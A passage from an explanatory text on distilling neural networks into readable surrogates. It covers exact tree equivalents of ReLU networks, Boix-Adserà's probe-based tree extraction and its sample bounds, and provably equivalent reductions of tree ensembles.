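Such a tree is hard to read because of its size and because each test can involve every feature. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. A single input reaches only one leaf, whose formula is an exact local surrogate for the network. The formula stays exact under any change to the input that doesn't switch a unit on or off.

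The equivalence is exact only for piecewise-linear networks. Monke and colleagues can approximate smooth units with many short linear pieces, but each extra piece makes the tree larger. Transformers calculate attention weights with exponentials, so this construction cannot produce an exact tree for the language models discussed earlier.

### Extracting a tree from the weights

A researcher can also look for a small tree that the network computes implicitly, instead of converting every unit. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its definition of distillation, an algorithm receives the network's weights and a sample of inputs from an unknown distribution μ, and must choose a surrogate from a given class, such as small trees. The surrogate's error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the same PAC guarantee that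 Ozaki and colleagues gave for theirs. Their method used only the network's answers, and access to the weights can make the task much faster.

Running the network on chosen inputs is sometimes enough to find a simpler model that matches it. If the network's answer depends on only k of its d features, an algorithm can identify those features by changing the inputs and watching the output. The number of runs grows with k log d and 2<sup>k</sup>. Learning such a function from noisy examples is thought to take at least on the order of d<sup>k</sup> steps. With 100 features of which 5 matter, 2<sup>k</sup> is 32 and d<sup>k</sup> is 10 billion.

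Trees are harder. Finding a small tree by querying the network is NP-hard in general, meaning that no method is likely to be fast in every case. Boix-Adserà gets around this by assuming that the network has the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's internal activations on input x. A tree's intermediate steps are the combinations of conditions along its paths, such as "permanent job and no missed payments". The property requires that for every such combination S there is a list of coefficients w<sub>S</sub>, no longer than some limit τ, for which

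$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ meets every condition in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A simple linear formula can then read each step of the tree from the network's activations. The algorithm for binary features works as follows:

1. Start with the empty combination, which every input satisfies.
2. For each candidate combination, fit a linear formula to the network's activations and check how well it predicts whether an input meets the conditions. This is called a linear probe.
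3. Discard the combinations that fail, extend each of the others by one more condition in every possible way, and return to step 2 until the combinations reach the maximum depth.
4. For each combination found, estimate how often the network answers yes and no on inputs that meet it.
5. Find the tree, built only from these combinations, that agrees with the network most often. Dynamic programming does this efficiently by solving each subtree once and reusing the result.

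The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of combinations with short coefficient lists. If B is the maximum length of φ(x), at most about 2<sup>3k+4</sup>τ²B² combinations of k conditions can pass the probe, however many features there are.

When all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of activations, the size of the tree, 1/ε and τ. For other distributions it also grows with 2<sup>r</sup>, where r is the tree's depth, so the guarantee is useful mainly for shallow trees. If a network represents a step only weakly, as Lampinen and colleagues found for hard features, the coefficients have to be larger, which increases τ and the running time.

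Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 binary features. He changed step 3 to keep a fixed number of the best combinations in each round. The table shows the smallest number that recovered all five trees of each depth, or, for depth 5, the largest number he tried:

| Depth | Combinations kept per round | Inputs on which the extracted tree was right | Probes | Share of all possible probes |
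|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all five trees | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Keeping too few combinations made the trees less accurate. At depth 5, keeping only 10 per round produced trees that were right on 74% of inputs on average.

These results support the linear representation property for networks known to have learned a small tree. They don't show that networks trained on real data compute small trees, and Boix-Adserà expects many do not. He hopes the same approach of finding the intermediate steps first and then assembling them will work for more expressive surrogates.

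### How many inputs does distillation need?

If the class of surrogates contains a perfect match for the network, distillation needs few sample inputs. It needs none when the number of possible inputs is finite, because the algorithm can use the weights to compute the network's answer to every input and then find the surrogate that gives the same answers. For a countably infinite set of inputs, Boix-Adserà proves that about ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to keep the error below ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided the class can match the network to any desired accuracy. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 300 samples, the same number needed to test a surrogate the builder has already chosen. Unlike in the formula used by Ozaki and colleagues, the sample size doesn't increase with the number of possible surrogates. The algorithm uses the samples only to identify which part of the input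 space matters, and can then choose a surrogate that matches the network throughout that part.

The formula ignores computing time. A perfect surrogate may exist and still be hard to find, as it was for the ResNet-20 students.

When no surrogate in the class is perfect, the aim is to get within ε of the best one, and this can take far more samples. In Boix-Adserà's example, the network always answers 0, and the possible inputs form m pairs. Every available surrogate answers 1 to one input in each pair and 0 to the other, so it is always wrong about one of the two. The best surrogate makes its mistakes on the rarer input of each pair. The weights give no information about which one is rarer, so the algorithm has to estimate this from samples for nearly every pair. It needs at least

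$$n \ge \frac{m}{20{,}000\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to succeed with 99% confidence, for ε up to 0.01. With a million pairs and ε = 0.01, that is 500,000. For some infinite classes, no finite number of samples is enough.

The second case matters more in practice because most readable surrogates are imperfect. The example is deliberately extreme, and many classes need far fewer samples. But it shows that knowing a network completely isn't enough to identify its best imperfect surrogate, because the best one also depends on which inputs are common.

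### Surrogates with guaranteed equivalence

Some methods accept a surrogate only if it provably equals the original on every permitted input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes several, most of them for ensembles of decision trees.

Vidal and Schiffer's method produces the smallest single tree equivalent to the ensemble. The ensemble's tests divide the input space into boxes, and its answer is constant within each box. Dynamic programming finds the smallest tree for each group of boxes and combines the results. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and so is even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble, although comparing two single trees is quick.

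Emine and colleagues (2025) keep the ensemble but remove as many of its trees as they can, adjusting the weights of the others. According to the survey, their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Find a small set of weighted trees that gives the original answers on a list of inputs.
2. Search the whole input space for an input on which the reduced and original ensembles disagree. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1.

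The algorithm stops when the search proves that no such input exists. This proof is much stronger than passing a test on a million random inputs, because it also covers rare inputs.

For ReLU networks, similar solvers can find units that are always on or always off over the permitted inputs. Removing the units that are always off doesn't change the network's outputs on those inputs, and some of the units that are always on can be merged into other parts of the network. The resulting network is smaller and gives identical outputs on those inputs, but it usually isn't readable. The size of modern networks limits the use of these exact methods.

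| Original model | Exact surrogate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Smallest equivalent tree | Finding it is NP-hard, and it may be large |
| Tree ensemble | Fewer trees, with new weights | Each search for a disagreement can be slow |
| ReLU network | Tree with a linear formula at each leaf | Up to 2<sup>n</sup> leaves for n units |
| ReLU network | Smaller ReLU network | Limited to fairly small networks, and still hard to read |

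Builders can often get a smaller surrogate by requiring equivalence only on plausible inputs. Yajima and Matsui (2026) score how typical each input is and enforce equivalence only in a region that contains a chosen share of the data. Akkerman and colleagues (2026) also leave out inputs on which the original ensemble has low confidence, which allows further reductions. These guarantees are as strong as before within the region, but they don't cover the unfamiliar or borderline inputs outside it.
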